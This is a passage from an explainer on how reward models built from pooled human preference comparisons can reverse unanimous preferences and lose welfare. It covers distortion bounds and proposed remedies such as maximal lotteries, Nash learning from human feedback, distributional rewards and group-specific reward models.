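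They also reversed 22.7% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous. Together with the overall reversal rate of 17.5%, these rates suggest that everyone agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, so reversals of unanimous preferences made up only about 0.6% of all pairs.

This is decent evidence for the defenders, at least when five people rate each pair. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same comparisons they used to fit the rewards. Training a chatbot on those rewards would favour new responses with high scores, and the reversal rate among those could be higher or lower. Their reward functions were also much simpler than the large neural networks AI companies use. And five people agreeing doesn't prove that everyone would, so some of the reversals may have contradicted agreement that arose only because of who took part.

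### What comparisons leave out

Even without a reversal, pooled comparisons can favour a response that does people much less good. In another constructed example, 30% of raters get a utility of 1 from a technical answer and 0 from a simple one. The other 70% get 0 from the technical answer and 0.1 from the simple one. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using 10 times their own utilities as scores.

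The first group almost always chooses the technical answer, while the second chooses the simple one 73% of the time. The simple answer therefore wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. But its average utility is 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the technical answer.

The ratio of the best possible average utility to the average a method achieves measures how much welfare the method loses. In the example, this ratio is about 4.3. A method's distortion is the largest value the ratio can take, given the comparisons used. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how large distortion can be when all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The symbol η denotes the number that multiplies raters' utilities, which was 10 in the example. When η is higher, raters choose their preferred response more reliably.

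Halpern and colleagues report that maximising a Bradley-Terry reward, with no penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, has a worst-case distortion of at least about η when η is large. This distortion grows no faster than η². They also report that no method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Much of the possible loss therefore comes from relying on comparisons, which do not record how much each choice matters to the rater.

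These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare real chatbots lose. The calculation also puts everyone's utility on the same 0-to-1 scale, the kind of comparison between people that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle.

Developers could learn more by asking each rater for more than one comparison. With only one per rater, they can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split into two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, under assumptions about the form of those preferences. Developers would have to keep each rater's answers together and trust those assumptions.

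### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for a missing comparison is to collect it, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. Four responses form 6 pairs, 20 form 190, and a chatbot can write far more than 20 responses to a prompt. Developers can give extra weight to pairs that raters compared less often, but this doesn't help with pairs that nobody compared.

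Developers can also require unanimous preferences to hold. Ge and colleagues propose a method that ranks each response by how many others a majority prefers it to. The method allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that match every unanimous preference. If all raters chose A over B in the four-response example, it would rank A above B, however rarely developers had asked for that comparison. But a single dissenting answer, whether honest, careless or strategic, removes this protection. The method also requires solving many small optimisation problems, and it fails if no linear reward satisfies all the unanimous preferences.

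Nasipuri and colleagues avoid that failure by allowing a small correction to each response's score, and penalising the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong. In the Habermas Machine data, their method reduced reversals of unanimous preferences from 2.24% to 0.44%, and of other majority preferences from 22.7% to 1.7%. It also ran in about a quarter of the time their linear Bradley-Terry fit took. Some reversals remain in these figures because the corrections apply only to responses in the data, so developers have to score new responses with the linear part alone.

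Another approach replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores red highest, although a majority likes blue best.

A maximal lottery would always choose blue. This rule gives each option a probability of being chosen, so that on average at least as many people prefer its choice to any alternative as prefer the alternative. When majorities go in a circle, with red beating green, green beating blue and blue beating red, it can choose at random among them. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea by training a chatbot to write responses that people would prefer to those of any competing chatbot. Halpern and colleagues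 report that this method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

But with a maximal lottery, the two people who like blue least always get blue. Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the lottery, however close the copy is. The method still needs an estimate of how people would choose between responses they have not compared.

Many developers already use only the majority's choice on each pair, but this does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule based only on these majority choices can reverse a unanimous preference when rewards must be linear. A 51% majority and a unanimous vote give such a rule the same input, so it cannot give priority to the unanimous one.

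Developers can instead try to preserve the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each response. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others whether a response avoided harm, and their method detected the conflict. Giving less credit to responses with widely varying scores made the reward model much less likely to favour responses that comply with "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Developers still have to choose how strongly to penalise disagreement, and a heavy penalty would also lower the scores of information that a minority badly needs, such as advice about the Pell Grant.

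Fitting separate reward models to different groups could protect that minority. If the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to, it can give richer and poorer students different answers. If it must give everyone the same answer, developers have to decide how to weigh the groups. A 2024 proposal called MaxMin-RLHF raises the score of whichever group is worst off. Each separate model has fewer comparisons to learn from, and developers must identify the groups, perhaps by collecting personal information, and recruit people from each. *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* (de Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas, 2025) finds that panels generally make better decisions for a population if they reflect combinations of characteristics, such as age and income together, not just each one separately.

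Fitting a separate model to each of the three groups would not by itself fix the four-response example if developers used only the original three comparisons and a small penalty to keep the scores finite. The model for the 40% group would still wrongly score B above A, because B beat D, which beat C, while A beat only C. The model for the 50% group would also wrongly score B above A, even though everyone within each group has the same preferences. Because of that agreement, a few comparisons of A with B would then be enough to correct both models.
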